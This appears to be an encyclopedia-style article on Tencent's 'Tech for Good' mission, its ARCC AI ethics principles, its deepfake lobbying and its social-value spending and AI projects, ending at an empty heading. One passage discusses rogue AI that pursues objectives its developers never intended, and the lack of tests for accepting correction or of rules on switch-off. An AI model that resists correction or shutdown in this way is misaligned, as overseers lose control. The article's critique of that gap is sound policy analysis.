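# Tencent's "Tech for Good" mission and its application to AI

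## How "Tech for Good" became Tencent's mission, 2017 to 2019

"Tech for Good" (*keji xiangshan*, 科技向善, literally "technology toward good") is the mission phrase of Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, which now presents it as the foundation of its work on artificial intelligence. Tencent started in Shenzhen in November 1998 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since June 2004. Its best-known product is WeChat (Weixin inside China), which Fortune's *Pony Ma* describes as the model of a "super-app". People use it to send messages, pay bills, order food and play games. Tencent reports more than a billion users of its messaging and social services in *AI向善 生态共创*, its social value report for 2024. It also publishes video games, runs a payment system and sells cloud computing and advertising to other businesses. Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), one of the founders, is chairman and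 chief executive.

A mission statement is a short text in which a company's leaders say what the company is for. A vision statement describes what they want it to become, and Tencent now combines the two. Leaders can rewrite a mission when they like, and because neither statement is a contract, a customer who thinks the company has betrayed its mission ordinarily has no grounds to sue. But managers can cite the mission when they set a budget or turn down a product, and critics can quote it against the company.

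Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does for society beyond its legal duties, usually voluntarily. China added the idea to its company law in 2006, according to Pandaily's *Tencent's Pony Ma Declares Company's New Mission And Vision Statement*, and large firms, most of them state-owned, began to issue CSR reports. Tencent issued its first in November 2008. The Hong Kong exchange requires listed companies to publish an ESG report, a yearly account of their environmental, social and governance conduct. Tencent's *Tech for Good*, the English version of its CSR report for 2018, describes the CSR report as a supplement to the ESG report.

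### From a research theme to a slogan

Before 2019, Tencent's vision was to become the "most respected" internet company, and its mission was to improve people's quality of life through online services. Accounts differ on how old that mission was. Sun wrote in *Tencent celebrates 21st anniversary with new corporate philosophy* that the company had used it for 14 years. Tencent's 2018 CSR report dates it to the company's founding, while Pandaily reported that Tencent had no official mission until the second half of 2018. The old wording covered the benefits of technology but not its harms.

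The new phrase came from Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house policy research body. The institute's *Tech for Good*, a page introducing the project, dates it "from 2017" and defines the phrase as spreading the benefits of new technology to most people and taking enough responsibility in products and services to prevent misuse. CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a biographical note from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, credits the institute's dean, Si Xiao (Jason Si), with starting the project. In July 2017 the state newspaper *People's Daily* criticised Tencent's popular mobile game *Honor of Kings*, and the company's share price fell sharply, as TechNode later recalled. Tencent gives only the year the project started, so it is unclear whether the criticism came first.

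Tech for Good made its public debut on 20 January 2018 at a Research Institute forum with the theme "Overload", where Tony Zhang (Zhang Zhidong), a co-founder and former chief technology officer, spoke. The institute attributes to Zhang the line that Tech for Good "is product ability", which makes it a skill for product teams more than a cause for donors. In May 2018 Seng Yee Lau, the senior executive in charge of Tencent's global branding, attended a "Tech for Good Summit" of technology companies in Paris at the French president's invitation. Lau talked about education and the warnings that WeChat attaches to rumours.

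On 30 September 2018 Tencent reorganised its business groups so as to sell more to industry and government. The company later moved the birth of the mission back to this date: in Tencent's *腾讯发布新蓝图，“可持续社会价值创新”成为核心战略* (2021), a press release, it lists the Tech for Good mission and vision among the things the reorganisation put forward. Its own earlier documents are more tentative. In Tencent's *腾讯二十 向善而行* (2019), the Chinese CSR report for 2018, the company was still "exploring" how to work the phrase into its mission, and Ma wrote only of a hope that it would become part of it. (The English version is not consistent. Ma has the same hope in the opening letter, and some pages later the company writes of "the mission of 'Tech for Good'" as though it had one.)

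A second forum, titled "Relaunch", followed on 11 January 2019, with a speech by Guo Kaitian, a senior vice president. In early May, Ma posted about the phrase on WeChat Moments, the app's feed for friends. The only explicit date for the post, 4 May 2019, comes from an essay by Zhou Yu, an editor at the Chinese business site Huxiu. Schneider published a full translation of the essay in *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy*. Pandaily reported that Ma had posted "yesterday", but its report is undated.

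News coverage of a speech Lau had just given in Dubai fits that date. On 2 May, Xinhua's *China's Tencent advocates "AI for Good" at AI Everything Summit in Dubai* (2019) called Tech for Good a "concept". On 6 May, *China Daily* printed the speech under the headline *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people* (Lau, 2019), with an introduction that described Tech for Good as Tencent's "mission statement".

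Even after the post, the Huanqiu reporter 陈 (2019), in *马化腾再谈“科技向善”*, reported that Ma still hoped the phrase would become Tencent's vision and mission when he spoke at the Digital China Summit on 6 May. Some weeks later, Zhou asked whether anyone had officially announced the change and pointed out that the company's website still carried the old text.

### Charity, or an examination of harm

Zhou also noticed that people at Tencent meant different things by the phrase. Some meant charity, as in Ma (2018), *Tech has the power to help the underprivileged, says Pony Ma*, an article for *The Economist*'s annual "The World in 2019". The article centres on 9.9 Charity Day, Tencent's yearly online appeal, which had by then raised almost 2.1 billion yuan (about $309 million) from 49.5 million people for more than 7,300 organisations. Ma also wrote that AI could help overworked doctors by compiling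 their reports, examining medical images and matching images with genetic data to suggest treatments. He did not discuss harm done by technology companies.

The other meaning was self-examination, in that firms that profited from technology should deal with the new problems it had brought. Zhou's examples include information overload, online rumours, weak data security, the use of data to charge loyal customers more, and jobs lost to AI. On 6 May Ma said that people should use technology well and avoid abusing it, and that technology should solve the problems its own development creates. Two weeks later, *No longer a disruptor, Tencent turns sights on industrial internet* (Azmi, 2019) reported that Ma was again stressing the need to end harmful uses.

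A company can run a charity programme without changing its business, but a serious examination of harm has to include the products that earn its money, and some of the remedies will reduce revenue.

Tencent seems to have used "Tech for Good" to mean both charity and self-examination during the same period, with Ma choosing between the two meanings by audience. Zhou instead describes a move over time from charity to self-examination. But the "Overload" forum, which was about a harm, took place ten months before the charity-focused article in *The Economist*. That article appeared in November 2018, the same month Ma told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that platform companies should take the lead in bearing responsibility for their products (South China Morning Post, 2018).

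In a *Financial Times* interview summarised by the marketing news service WARC, Lau traced "tech for good" to the philosophical idea that human good comes from within the individual rather than being enforced by governments. Lau said that as the company grew more important, it should begin to ask "what's the soul of the company". On privacy, Lau called the European Union's data protection law "a huge inspiration" and said that Tencent must hold itself to a higher standard of integrity than the law requires.

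Lau's version is in some tension with a proposal on technology ethics and Tech for Good that Ma had submitted in March 2019 as a deputy to China's national legislature. Ma called on the state to set ethical guidelines for new technologies, and he asked for clearer rules on data and safety standards for AI applications. A company may want to do more than the law demands and also want better law. But Lau would leave the company to judge whether it is doing good, whereas Ma's proposal would give part of that judgement to regulators.

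### The first sceptics

Zhou's essay is the earliest long critique of the phrase in English translation. Schneider, who hosted a podcast on China's economy, translated it with a colleague. TechNode's *Tencent wants to do good* carried Schneider's partial translation on 12 July 2019 and dates the original to 25 June. That date fits the contents, since the latest article Zhou discusses at length came out on 12 June. Schneider dates the essay 24 July, which cannot be its first appearance because the partial translation was already out.

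Zhou believed that Tencent still cared about money. The company had always built products to sell, Zhou argued, so its slogan could only serve "commercialization and development". Growth had slowed across the Chinese internet because new users had become scarce and expensive to attract, and a company that kept its existing users' trust would at least avoid shrinking. Zhou also saw a strong tendency toward government relations from the start, citing an article that Si had published on 12 June in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's training school for officials.

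The people who promoted the phrase held jobs that make this reading plausible. The speaker page for Stanford Law School's *Digital Economy Best Practices Conference 2019* (2019) lists Si as dean of the Research Institute and Tencent's director of public policy. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology profile *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*, Guo had overseen public policy, legal affairs and public relations since 2007, and chaired both the institute and the company's charitable foundation. These posts don't prove a motive, but they do mean that the phrase developed in the part of Tencent that deals with officials and the press, away from the teams that build games or WeChat.

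Schneider argued more bluntly that the government had taken "a huge bite" out of Tencent's earnings by freezing the approvals that let companies charge for new video games, and that Ma then "caught the Corporate Social Responsibility bug". In Schneider's view, Tencent's CSR had more to do, for the time being, with appeasing the government than the public. The phrase "Tech for Good" goes back to 2017, so the 2018 freeze cannot explain its origin. But the freeze may well explain why Ma picked up the theme in 2019, after researchers had been promoting it for more than a year.

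The company's best answer is in Si's article, which acknowledges self-interest. Si called Tech for Good a social responsibility that technology companies cannot shirk, and also a source of advantage. Si expected the firms that looked for new solutions to the problems of digital society and kept creating value for users to pull ahead in the next round of competition. Zhou, who wanted technology companies to build fair systems for settling disputes among their users, similarly expected a better-behaved Tencent to beat the existing one. Neither works through the harder case, in which protecting users loses money and no regulator is pressing the company to do it.

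### The statement of 11 November 2019

Tencent announced the full wording of its new mission and vision on its 21st anniversary, in an internal letter from Ma and the company's president, Martin Lau, and in a public version titled with that wording, *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019). Pandaily's *Tencent Renews Company Mission and Vision* describes it as part of the third version of a corporate culture that Tencent first wrote down in 2003. Ma later confirmed the year in Tencent's *Corporate Social Responsibility Report 2019* (2020), writing that Tech for Good had become an integral part of the mission and vision "last year". The phrase had stood alone in May, but the new wording placed it second, after value for users. *Our vision & mission*, a page on Tencent's website, still had the same wording in July 2026.

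The central sentence describes technology as a tool and its use for good as "a conscious choice". Lau had made a similar point in May in an essay on the news site 环球网 (2019), writing that innovation is neither good nor bad in itself and that what matters is the person using it. This view holds people responsible, including the company's own managers, who cannot excuse a harmful product by saying that technology was heading that way. But a company that thinks of its products as neutral tools can also more easily blame users for misusing them. A feed or a game is not a neutral tool, because its designers have already decided what it will encourage.

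Tencent described the choice as providing better products and services and continuing to raise users' productivity and quality of life. This was almost the same as its old mission, but Tencent also pledged to build social responsibility into its products. Previously, a foundation and a CSR department had done most of that work.

Tencent's examples lean toward charity. It listed its foundation, a donation and missing-person platform after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, and its annual giving day. Its AI examples were technology that helps search for abducted and lost children, and Tencent Miying, a product that helps doctors read medical images. In *Tencent Marks Anniversary by Touting Its Tech as Good for Society*, a report for the Chinese business publication Caixin, Ding (2019) took this as a sign that Tencent's corporate social responsibility strategy had come to rely more heavily on its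 advanced technology.

Tencent addressed harm under the heading "Knowing what to do, and what not to do", where it called technology a double-edged sword and made its one concrete promise. The company said that during 2019 it had put its system for limiting minors' playing time into all its games, and that games which failed to join the system would "cease operation". This is fairly firm for a corporate promise, because it specifies the conduct, sets a penalty that costs Tencent money, and would in principle let an outsider check whether a given game had the system or had closed. But Tencent remained the only enforcer, and it said its measures were "viewed as" among the strictest without saying by whom. The promise also covered the area where the government had pressed hardest, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do unprompted.

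Tencent made no such promise about AI. It did not name any use of AI it would refuse or any system it would switch off, and it left out ARCC, the AI ethics framework it had drawn up the year before.

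## How Ma and Tencent's researchers applied the mission to AI, 2018 to 2021

ARCC started as a set of questions that Ma asked on 17 September 2018 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He asked whether AI could in future be knowable, controllable, available and reliable. He wanted to know whether its algorithms could become clear enough to explain, how people could stop it from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and whether a particular person would still be held responsible for its decisions. He also asked whether as many people as possible could share its benefits, and whether it could repair its own flaws fast enough to be safe. Ma offered no answers and hoped only to set people in the industry thinking, according to the Chinese text of the speech in CDA数据分析师 (2018), *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, spoke the same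 morning and presented four principles of AI ethics, with safety and controllability first.

According to Tencent Research Institute, Si translated the four words in Ma's questions into English as "available, reliable, comprehensible, and controllable" because the initials sound like "ark", and compared the result to Noah's ark. The new order moved "available" to the front and "controllable" to the end. More significantly, Si turned the questions into principles, so "can AI be controllable?" became "AI should be controllable", although Ma had left open the possibility that the answer was no.

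### What the four words ask of a developer

The fullest explanation for outsiders is the World Economic Forum's May 2019 article *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, which TechNode reprinted under Si's name. Tencent Research Institute's slides, *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), list the duties under each word in more detail.

Si wrote that developers should make AI available to as many people as possible, including elderly people, disabled people and people in developing areas. Si also treated fairness as part of availability, so developers should use accurate, complete and representative data and remove bias during design. Si's example was Miying, a medical imaging product that Tencent later cited in its mission statement. According to Si, Miying worked with radiologists in hundreds of hospitals and had detected hundreds of thousands of high-risk cases, which it passed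 to experts. Those figures show how widely hospitals used the product but not whether patients did better. The institute set no target for access, did not define fairness, and listed audits and impact assessments only as "potential mechanisms".

A reliable system should withstand cyberattacks, protect personal data and pass testing before release. Here Si cited Tencent's self-driving cars, which had covered more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before the company got a licence to test them on public roads in Shenzhen. An ordinary driver might cover that distance in a month. The slides call for "reasonable expectations of performance", but the institute never said how safe a car, or anything else, would have to be. (In 2019 Si wanted AI to protect "digital, physical and political security". By April 2020 the institute had replaced "political" with "social".)

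"Comprehensible" is about explanation. Si conceded that even the people who build a neural network can't understand its inner layers, and that after a crash it might take years to find out what an algorithm did wrong. The institute proposed giving different audiences different amounts of information. Regulators need technical detail, while users need to know what a system is for, what it can't do and how it may affect them. The institute also said people should be able to challenge a decision and get a remedy for harm. This is the most demanding part of ARCC, and Si wrote that companies "should be required" to inform their customers. But the institute asked for explanations of particular decisions only "where appropriate", allowed for trade secrets, and named no office at Tencent to hear complaints.

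Under "controllable", humans should keep effective control and take responsibility for what AI does. A developer should set a boundary on where it applies AI and make sure the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Si gave no example from Tencent's products. The institute also did not say where the boundary lies, the same gap as in Tencent's mission statement.

On 17 June 2019 a government expert committee issued national principles in vocabulary similar to Tencent's, calling for AI systems to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019). Baidu had used some of the same language, so the overlap doesn't show that the committee borrowed from Tencent. The committee also wanted developers to avoid monopolies over data and platforms, a subject that Tencent's researchers left out of ARCC.

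The institute's slides also set out three goals for rebuilding trust in digital society. The first is trust in technology, which includes ARCC. The second is individual happiness, meaning digital wellbeing and personal development. The third is a sustainable society, which includes "tech for social good". So five months after Tencent adopted the mission, its own researchers placed the phrase alongside ARCC, not above it, whereas Tencent now treats Tech for Good as the foundation. Under the older arrangement, a product could do well on social benefit, for instance by diagnosing patients in poor counties, and still fail on trust.

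### Misuse, and systems that nobody misused

In the 2018 speech, Ma worried mostly about criminals. Xu (2018) reported in *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* that Ma warned people in China were already using AI to spread computer viruses less visibly and target online fraud more precisely. Ma responded that Tencent's security team used AI to catch them. This fits the mission's later wording, which describes technology as a tool and using it for good as a choice. If that view is right, the danger comes mainly from people who choose to misuse technology, and a company can address it by policing them and choosing good projects itself.

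Seng Yee Lau conceded more in the Dubai speech, which Xinhua dates to 1 May 2019. There Lau introduced "AI for Good" as the form that Tech for Good takes in AI, and said that the technology was so "dynamic and unpredictable" that unintended consequences might follow. Lau rejected "neutral technology" as a goal and proposed "Responsible AI", whose key component was human reflection and intervention. (Lau's view of innovation as neither good nor bad, in the essay for 环球网, is compatible with this if Lau meant that technology starts out neutral and people shouldn't leave it that way.)

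But Lau's examples were of AI doing useful things. Tencent's AI helped restore corroded art in the Mogao Caves, and a team that included its AI Lab came second in a contest to grow cucumbers in an automated greenhouse. Tencent's system for locating colorectal polyps was 96.93 per cent accurate, but that figure means little without the number of patients or of false alarms. "Responsible AI" was supposed to be about people intervening to stop or change a system, but Lau described no case in which someone at Tencent had done so.

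Si came closest to describing harm that nobody intended, writing that malfunction is not malevolence and that good intentions don't rule out trouble. The article's cases include an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona and a facial recognition app that labelled African Americans as gorillas. Better testing and data might have prevented both of these unintended results, and ARCC covers testing and data under "reliable" and "available".

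"Controllable" nominally covers a system that passes its tests and then pursues its objective in a way its developers never intended. Under the heading of precaution, the slides even include an instruction to developers to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most mental work) and superintelligence (AI that would surpass them) serve humanity. But the institute suggested no way to achieve this. It proposed no test of whether a system accepts correction, no rule on who may switch one off, and no point at which a developer should stop. Making a human responsible settles whom to blame afterwards and may make developers more careful, but it does not give anyone control over the machine.

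The institute wanted benefits to outweigh the "controllable risks", and Si wanted safeguards against "foreseeable risks". Taken literally, both phrases leave out risks that people can neither foresee nor control, which are the ones people fear from a rogue AI.

Si was less alarmed by that fear than the article's headline suggests. Si called machines turning on their makers a "trendy topic", and argued that worries about a general AI wiping out humanity should not keep people from pursuing a better future with new technology, as long as they make sure that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. There was a fair case for this in 2019, when the harms on Si's list were real and general AI was speculative. Still, weighing benefits against risks works best where people can learn from a failure and try again, and extinction would allow no second attempt. Si also attributed public suspicion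 of AI to a lack of information, but the article's own list of accidents and biased systems would have given readers good reason to be suspicious.

At the Shanghai conference in August 2019, Ma, Tencent's chief executive, said that AI was developing from specialized to general-purpose and moving toward autonomy, and he seemed encouraged by this. He said that AI could now handle the enormous number of possible decisions in *Honor of Kings*, and that this boded well for its use in the physical world. *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome* (Qiu, 2019) reported that Ma also called global governance and cooperation essential. But ARCC does not make a developer's duties stricter as a system becomes more autonomous.

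### Ethics first, or ethics instead of law

In the article, Si placed ARCC at the light end of a range of rules, with social conventions, moral rules and self-regulation, including the AI principles of Google and Microsoft. Binding standards and regulations are heavier, such as the laws that many countries were writing for self-driving cars. They are followed by criminal law, for people who use AI maliciously, and then international law, with a possible United Nations convention on lethal autonomous weapons. Si expected new laws for AI in addition to principles like ARCC, and the institute wrote in its summary that "ethics is just the beginning".

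Ma had by then asked the state for some of those laws. His March 2019 proposal to the National People's Congress had three parts, according to a summary by the Huanqiu reporter 陈. In the first, Ma asked regulators to write ethical rules with companies, academics and the public, and to support self-regulation through ethics reviews, industry bodies and industry standards. He also wanted China to help build a common global framework for AI ethics. In the second, he called for faster work on law, covering the data rules and safety standards and action against new crimes that involve data or AI. The third was about education, from ethics teaching to a national digital literacy programme. Lau told the Dubai audience that the proposal was the most important of seven motions Ma had submitted that year.

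Critics usually object that principles like ARCC are "ethics washing". Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, defines this as issuing non-binding ethical guidelines to escape regulation, which critics suspect both companies and governments of doing. TechNode raised this possibility in a note beneath its reprint of Si's article, asking whether Chinese technology leaders were serious about ethical AI.

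The best evidence for the charge comes from 2020. Chinese regulators had begun to write rules for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI, after a face-swapping app caused an outcry in 2019. Tencent owns streaming services, a film studio and games, all of which could use synthetic media. In May 2020 its Research Institute published a report on deepfakes, which Sheehan (2024) describes in detail in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. The institute called the word "deepfake" "amateur and unscientific" as a name for all AI-generated content and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. It acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference and accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but advised governments to be tolerant and prudent and not to rush.

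Tencent repeated the advice in its AI white paper that July. Hao (2020) reported in *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* that the company described deepfakes as a creative technology and urged regulators to "be prudent" and not clamp down on the benefits. At the launch, however, Si (2020) told the audience that AI needed laws, regulations and ethical norms to make it "knowable, controllable, usable and reliable". So Tencent used Ma's four words to support AI regulation in general while asking for restraint in regulating deepfakes.

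Si's launch speech also shows how Tencent applied "good" when the state and the company wanted the same thing. During the coronavirus outbreak, Tencent's image recognition had identified cars with number plates from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, and residents who were not wearing masks. Si presented both uses as examples of AI serving the public and called for technology to help save lives. Both may well have slowed infections, but they were also surveillance. Si did not discuss privacy or when the monitoring would end, although the institute's slides from that April had listed data protection and limits on AI's uses among a developer's duties.

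The campaign over deepfakes had mixed results for Tencent. Regulators adopted the term "deep synthesis", which had never appeared in Chinese state media before the institute's report. But the regulation they signed in November 2022 was binding and applied to AI-generated text and image enhancement as well as swapped faces. Companies had to label synthetic content, review what users asked for and received, and in some cases carry out security assessments. Sheehan thinks the institute may have helped widen the rules by advertising so many uses of the technology, though regulators may have planned a broad regulation anyway.

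Research on other companies suggests that Tencent's language was typical. *Strategising imaginaries* (Mao, Richter and Katzenbach, 2025) analysed documents that companies in China, Germany and the United States produced between 2017 and 2023. It found that companies used phrases such as "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for Good" as a form of "hedging", which helped them handle political differences between societies and steer through regulatory pressure in their own interest. The abstract names no companies, so this is not a finding about Tencent, but Lau used two of the three phrases in one speech in Dubai.

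Ma's proposal is the main evidence that Tencent wanted more than to keep the law away. A company with only that aim would be unlikely to have its chief executive ask the legislature for data rules and AI safety standards. But his request was broad, and he wanted industry to help write the ethical rules. Supporting law in general is easy for a company until someone drafts a rule that affects its products. Deepfakes were such a case, and Tencent argued for caution. It seems to have been trying to influence what the regulators wrote, which is ordinary lobbying, rather than to escape regulation altogether. Whether ARCC changed anything inside the company remains an open question.

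Chinese scholars were somewhat more inclined to rely on law. Zhu reviewed 262 Chinese journal articles on AI ethics, nearly all from 2019 and 2020, and found that 69 proposed legislation and 52 proposed ethical principles. Zhu concluded that the scholars preferred strong, binding rules to weak guidelines. The gap is modest, and articles with proposals typically made two or three, so some authors probably wanted both. They rarely criticised Chinese companies. They cited Google as an example of unethical AI 41 times and ByteDance eight times, and Tencent was not among the companies cited at least five times.

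When Ma spoke to the Shanghai conference again, on 8 July 2021, regulators were already punishing large internet companies. The competition authority had just announced 22 fines of 500,000 yuan (about $77,000) each for irregularities in merger deals, five of them against Tencent. Feng noted in *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes 'tech for good' at Shanghai AI conference* that Ma, who spoke by audio link, did not mention the crackdown. Ma said that what people knew about AI was still much less than what they didn't know. 阿思達克's *馬化騰指騰訊(00700.HK)將和國家天文臺共同發佈探星計劃 應用AI技術探索宇宙* (2021) reports him saying that pursuing Tech for Good meant promoting AI for good and making AI knowable, controllable, available and reliable. This placed ARCC under the mission, whereas the institute's slides had presented the two side by side. Ma also announced a project with the National Astronomical Observatory to search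 for stars.

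## The money and the projects under the mission, 2021 to 2026

Tencent had already committed money to the mission by the time Ma gave that speech. In a letter to employees on 19 April 2021, Ma announced that "sustainable innovations for social value" would join the consumer internet and services for industry as a third part of the company's strategy. Tencent said the same day that it would start with 50 billion yuan ($7.67 billion) for eight areas: basic science, education, rural development, carbon neutrality, supplies of food, energy and water, public emergencies, technology for older people, and public welfare.

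Ma presented these eight areas as priorities under China's "new development pattern", the government's name for its economic strategy, so Tencent had picked problems that the state already wanted solved. None of the eight covers online rumours, data security or compulsive gaming. Technology for older people is the area closest to a problem that internet companies helped create. In 2019, "Tech for Good" had meant both charity and self-examination. The new money went to charity, although of a more ambitious kind. AI was a tool for working on the eight areas rather than one of them.

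Tencent set up a Sustainable Social Value Organisation to manage the work, under Caitlyn Chen, a vice president who had headed Tencent News. Inside it, a "Tech-for-Good Lab Cluster" would start projects and turn the mature ones into separate studios. The projects did not have to make money, but Tencent doubted that donations alone could do enough and wanted the projects eventually to earn revenue to pay for new ones. It first planned to merge its charitable foundation into the unit, but in a later version of the press release it mentioned only "charitable activities". In the letter, which Tencent reprinted in Chinese later that year, the executives added that every employee, not just one division, shared responsibility for social value.

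Three days after the announcement, the Guangzhou newspaper *Southern Weekly* published a rare interview with Ma. He repeated the 2019 line that doing good is a choice, and said that support from society and the country had let Tencent grow. Ye wrote in *Tencent founder Pony Ma emphasises company's investment in social value* that the government had just fined the e-commerce company Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan and demanded a complete restructuring of its finance affiliate, Ant Group, and that people were speculating that Tencent would be next. (Ye was writing for the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owned.) Ma told *Southern Weekly* that Tencent was aware of the scrutiny of its businesses, including games.

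### The second 50 billion yuan

Tencent doubled the sum four months later. On 17 August 2021 China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "common prosperity", the policy of narrowing inequality, and senior officials said that rich people and companies should return more to society. Late the next day Tencent pledged another 50 billion yuan to raise poorer people's incomes, develop the countryside and improve local health care and education, according to *Tencent to Donate USD7.7 Billion to Promote China's 'Common Prosperity'* (Liao, 2021). *The party's over* (Ni, 2021) puts the two announcements less than 24 hours apart.

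Tencent may have prepared the pledge in advance, because Xi had told provincial officials early that year that common prosperity was a political as well as an economic matter. But the company openly placed its efforts within "China's wealth redistribution campaign" in a news release quoted in *China Daily*'s *Tencent announces 50b yuan social charity investment plan* (He, 2021). It confirmed both sums in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2021*, which described the second as support for the "Common Prosperity" initiative.

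Tencent could afford these sums: on the day of the pledge it reported a quarterly profit of 42.6 billion yuan, so each 50 billion was a little more than it earned in three months. According to Bloomberg's *Tencent Doubles Social Aid to $15 Billion as Scrutiny Grows* (2021), executives on the call with investors stressed Tencent's help for small businesses and its efforts against gaming addiction among children.

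### What Tencent has recorded as spent

The closest thing to a running account of the pledge is a column in Tencent's yearly results headed "SSV & CPP", which stands for sustainable social value and the common prosperity programme. The figures below come from Tencent's results for 2021 to 2025. Adjusted profit is the profit attributable to shareholders after Tencent removes items that it thinks obscure its core earnings.

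| Year | Social value and common prosperity (million yuan) | Adjusted profit (million yuan) | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 674 | 123,788 | 0.5% |
| 2022 | 5,763 | 115,649 | 5.0% |
| 2023 | 3,790 | 157,688 | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 2,570 | 222,703 | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 2,570 | 259,626 | 1.0% |

Tencent spent about 15.4 billion yuan over the five years, or 15 per cent of the 100 billion it pledged. At the 2025 rate, Tencent would need another 33 years to spend the rest.

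That is probably too harsh, because the column consists "mainly" of donations and expenses and may leave out investments, such as stakes in climate start-ups. It may also omit some donations. In 2021 Tencent contributed 1.513 billion yuan to its foundation in mainland China, more than twice the column's figure for that year. The adjusted measures are also unaudited. So 15.4 billion is the amount outsiders can trace, and the true total could be much higher.

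Tencent has not broken either pledge. It set no end date for the first and called the second "long-term and constant". But without a timetable, nobody can show that the company is late, so the pledges are much weaker than the headline sums suggest.

In April 2021 Tencent said that social value would become the foundation for developing its core businesses. Yet it excludes this spending when it calculates core earnings, along with items such as legal settlements and write-downs, and so treats social value as something outside the business. The exclusion also gives managers whom investors judge on adjusted profit less reason to cut the programme.

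Tencent said in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* that it had funded its social value work from "investment gains", which are what it makes on its stakes in other companies, and that this money was separate from research and development for its products. The separation can reassure shareholders, because a project to protect a glacier does not compete with WeChat for engineers' budgets. But it also means the money isn't intended to make WeChat safer. Tencent said it encourages its product teams to find social value in their own work, for instance by making apps easier for disabled people to use, but the 100 billion yuan doesn't measure that effort.

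In an article that Tencent published in March 2023, Ma wrote that investment in social value was as important as investment in research and development, and that it should not be the job of a separate department. In 2025 Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment, mainly computing equipment, data centres and property, which was about 31 times the amount it recorded for social value. The gap has widened, although a company can consider two things equally important without spending the same on both.

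The net gains from investee companies that Tencent excludes from its adjusted profit fell from 164.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 6.2 billion in 2023, then rose to 18.6 billion in 2024. These gains exceeded the recorded social spending in every year, so a shortage of them does not explain the decline in that spending.

### What the AI does, and who has checked

The hearing project has the most specific result. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, but users often struggle to pick out speech from background noise. Tencent's audio lab adapted noise-reduction technology from Tencent Meeting, the company's video-calling product, for implants and hearing aids. In the 2021 ESG report, the two chairs of Tencent's ESG working group wrote that the company and its partners had used Tencent's own AI to improve the "clarity and intelligibility" of implants by 40 per cent,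 at a lower price.

However, clarity and intelligibility are different, and a single percentage for both leaves it unclear whether patients understood 40 per cent more words or rated the sound 40 per cent higher. The executives cited no independent trial. Still, the project is a sensible application of the mission, because Tencent took a technology it had built for profit and gave it a second use for people who need it more.

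Ma's 2023 article describes another project, for people with impaired hearing, who cannot easily telephone an ambulance. Tencent used AI to let them contact 120, China's medical emergency number, by text, and Ma reported that first-aid centres in more than 40 cities had adopted the service. This is some evidence that it works, since the centres would have to deal with any failures. But Ma wrote only that such functions were "already potentially saving lives", which suggests that he did not have a count.

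The search for stars that Ma announced in July 2021 uses China's Five-hundred-meter Aperture Spherical radio Telescope (FAST, or "Sky Eye"). The AI helps astronomers look for pulsars, the dense remains of dead stars that send out regular pulses of radio waves. Ma listed the work among Tencent's achievements in 2023. Its results are easier to check than those of most of the other projects, because other researchers can observe a reported pulsar themselves. The work is also harmless and far removed from the disputes over feeds, games and personal data.

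In its 2025 ESG report, Tencent described AI that identifies species. The company says it helps field researchers collect data faster and more accurately, and lets members of the public help record city wildlife. A centre for environmental education and communications under China's environment ministry named the project one of the year's exemplary cases of conservation by business. The award shows official approval, but a biologist would still want to know the error rate before relying on the records.

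Two of Tencent's best-known AI examples predate the 2021 funding. One is Miying, which Si reported was used by hospitals, though Si gave no results for patients. The other is the search for missing people. Ding reported that in June 2019 Tencent had drawn praise for helping the Chinese police in a search with what it "described as 'artificial intelligence'". Ding's quotation marks are reasonable, because a successful search can depend as much on police work and old photographs as on software, and a company has good reason to credit the software.

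The newest project, the third round of Tencent's climate technology programme CarbonX, has no results yet. Tencent opened applications to AI teams around the world in December 2026, and teams have until 31 May 2027 to apply. Gadgets Magazine's *Tencent Launches CarbonX 3.0 to Put AI to Work on Climate Challenges* (2026) lists four subjects: forecasting typhoons and rainfall, predicting how the Earth's systems behave, running industry more cleanly, and speeding up the simulations engineers use in design. Selected teams will get real datasets and a test environment on Tencent Cloud.

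AI forecasting is easier to evaluate than AI for cleaner industry. Anyone with the forecast and the weather records can compare a typhoon's predicted track with its actual one, whereas judging cleaner industry requires an estimate of what a factory would have emitted without the AI.

An outside firm gave Tencent's 2025 ESG report "limited assurance", a lighter check than a full audit. This is useful for reported data, but it doesn't test whether the AI projects work, as a clinical trial or field test would. For evidence of what they achieved, readers mostly have to rely on Tencent's own description.

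Much of the other work under the mission depends less on AI:

- Tencent's yearly giving campaign raised 3.8 billion yuan from the public in 2023, up 15 per cent, as Tencent told shareholders. Most of the value here is in the platform, since the public's donations are not Tencent's own money.
- The New Cornerstone programme, announced in 2022, promises 10 billion yuan over ten years to 200 to 300 scientists. Together with the older Xplorer Prize, it had supported more than 430 by 2025. This is the rare Tencent pledge with a sum, a deadline and a number of recipients.
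- The emergency-response tool lets a bystander scan a code to call nearby volunteers and find a defibrillator. Ma traced the idea to the death of an employee who collapsed on a morning run. By March 2023 nearly 40 sites had similar systems, and Ma reported response times within four minutes.

### Adaptation to regulation, or an older commitment

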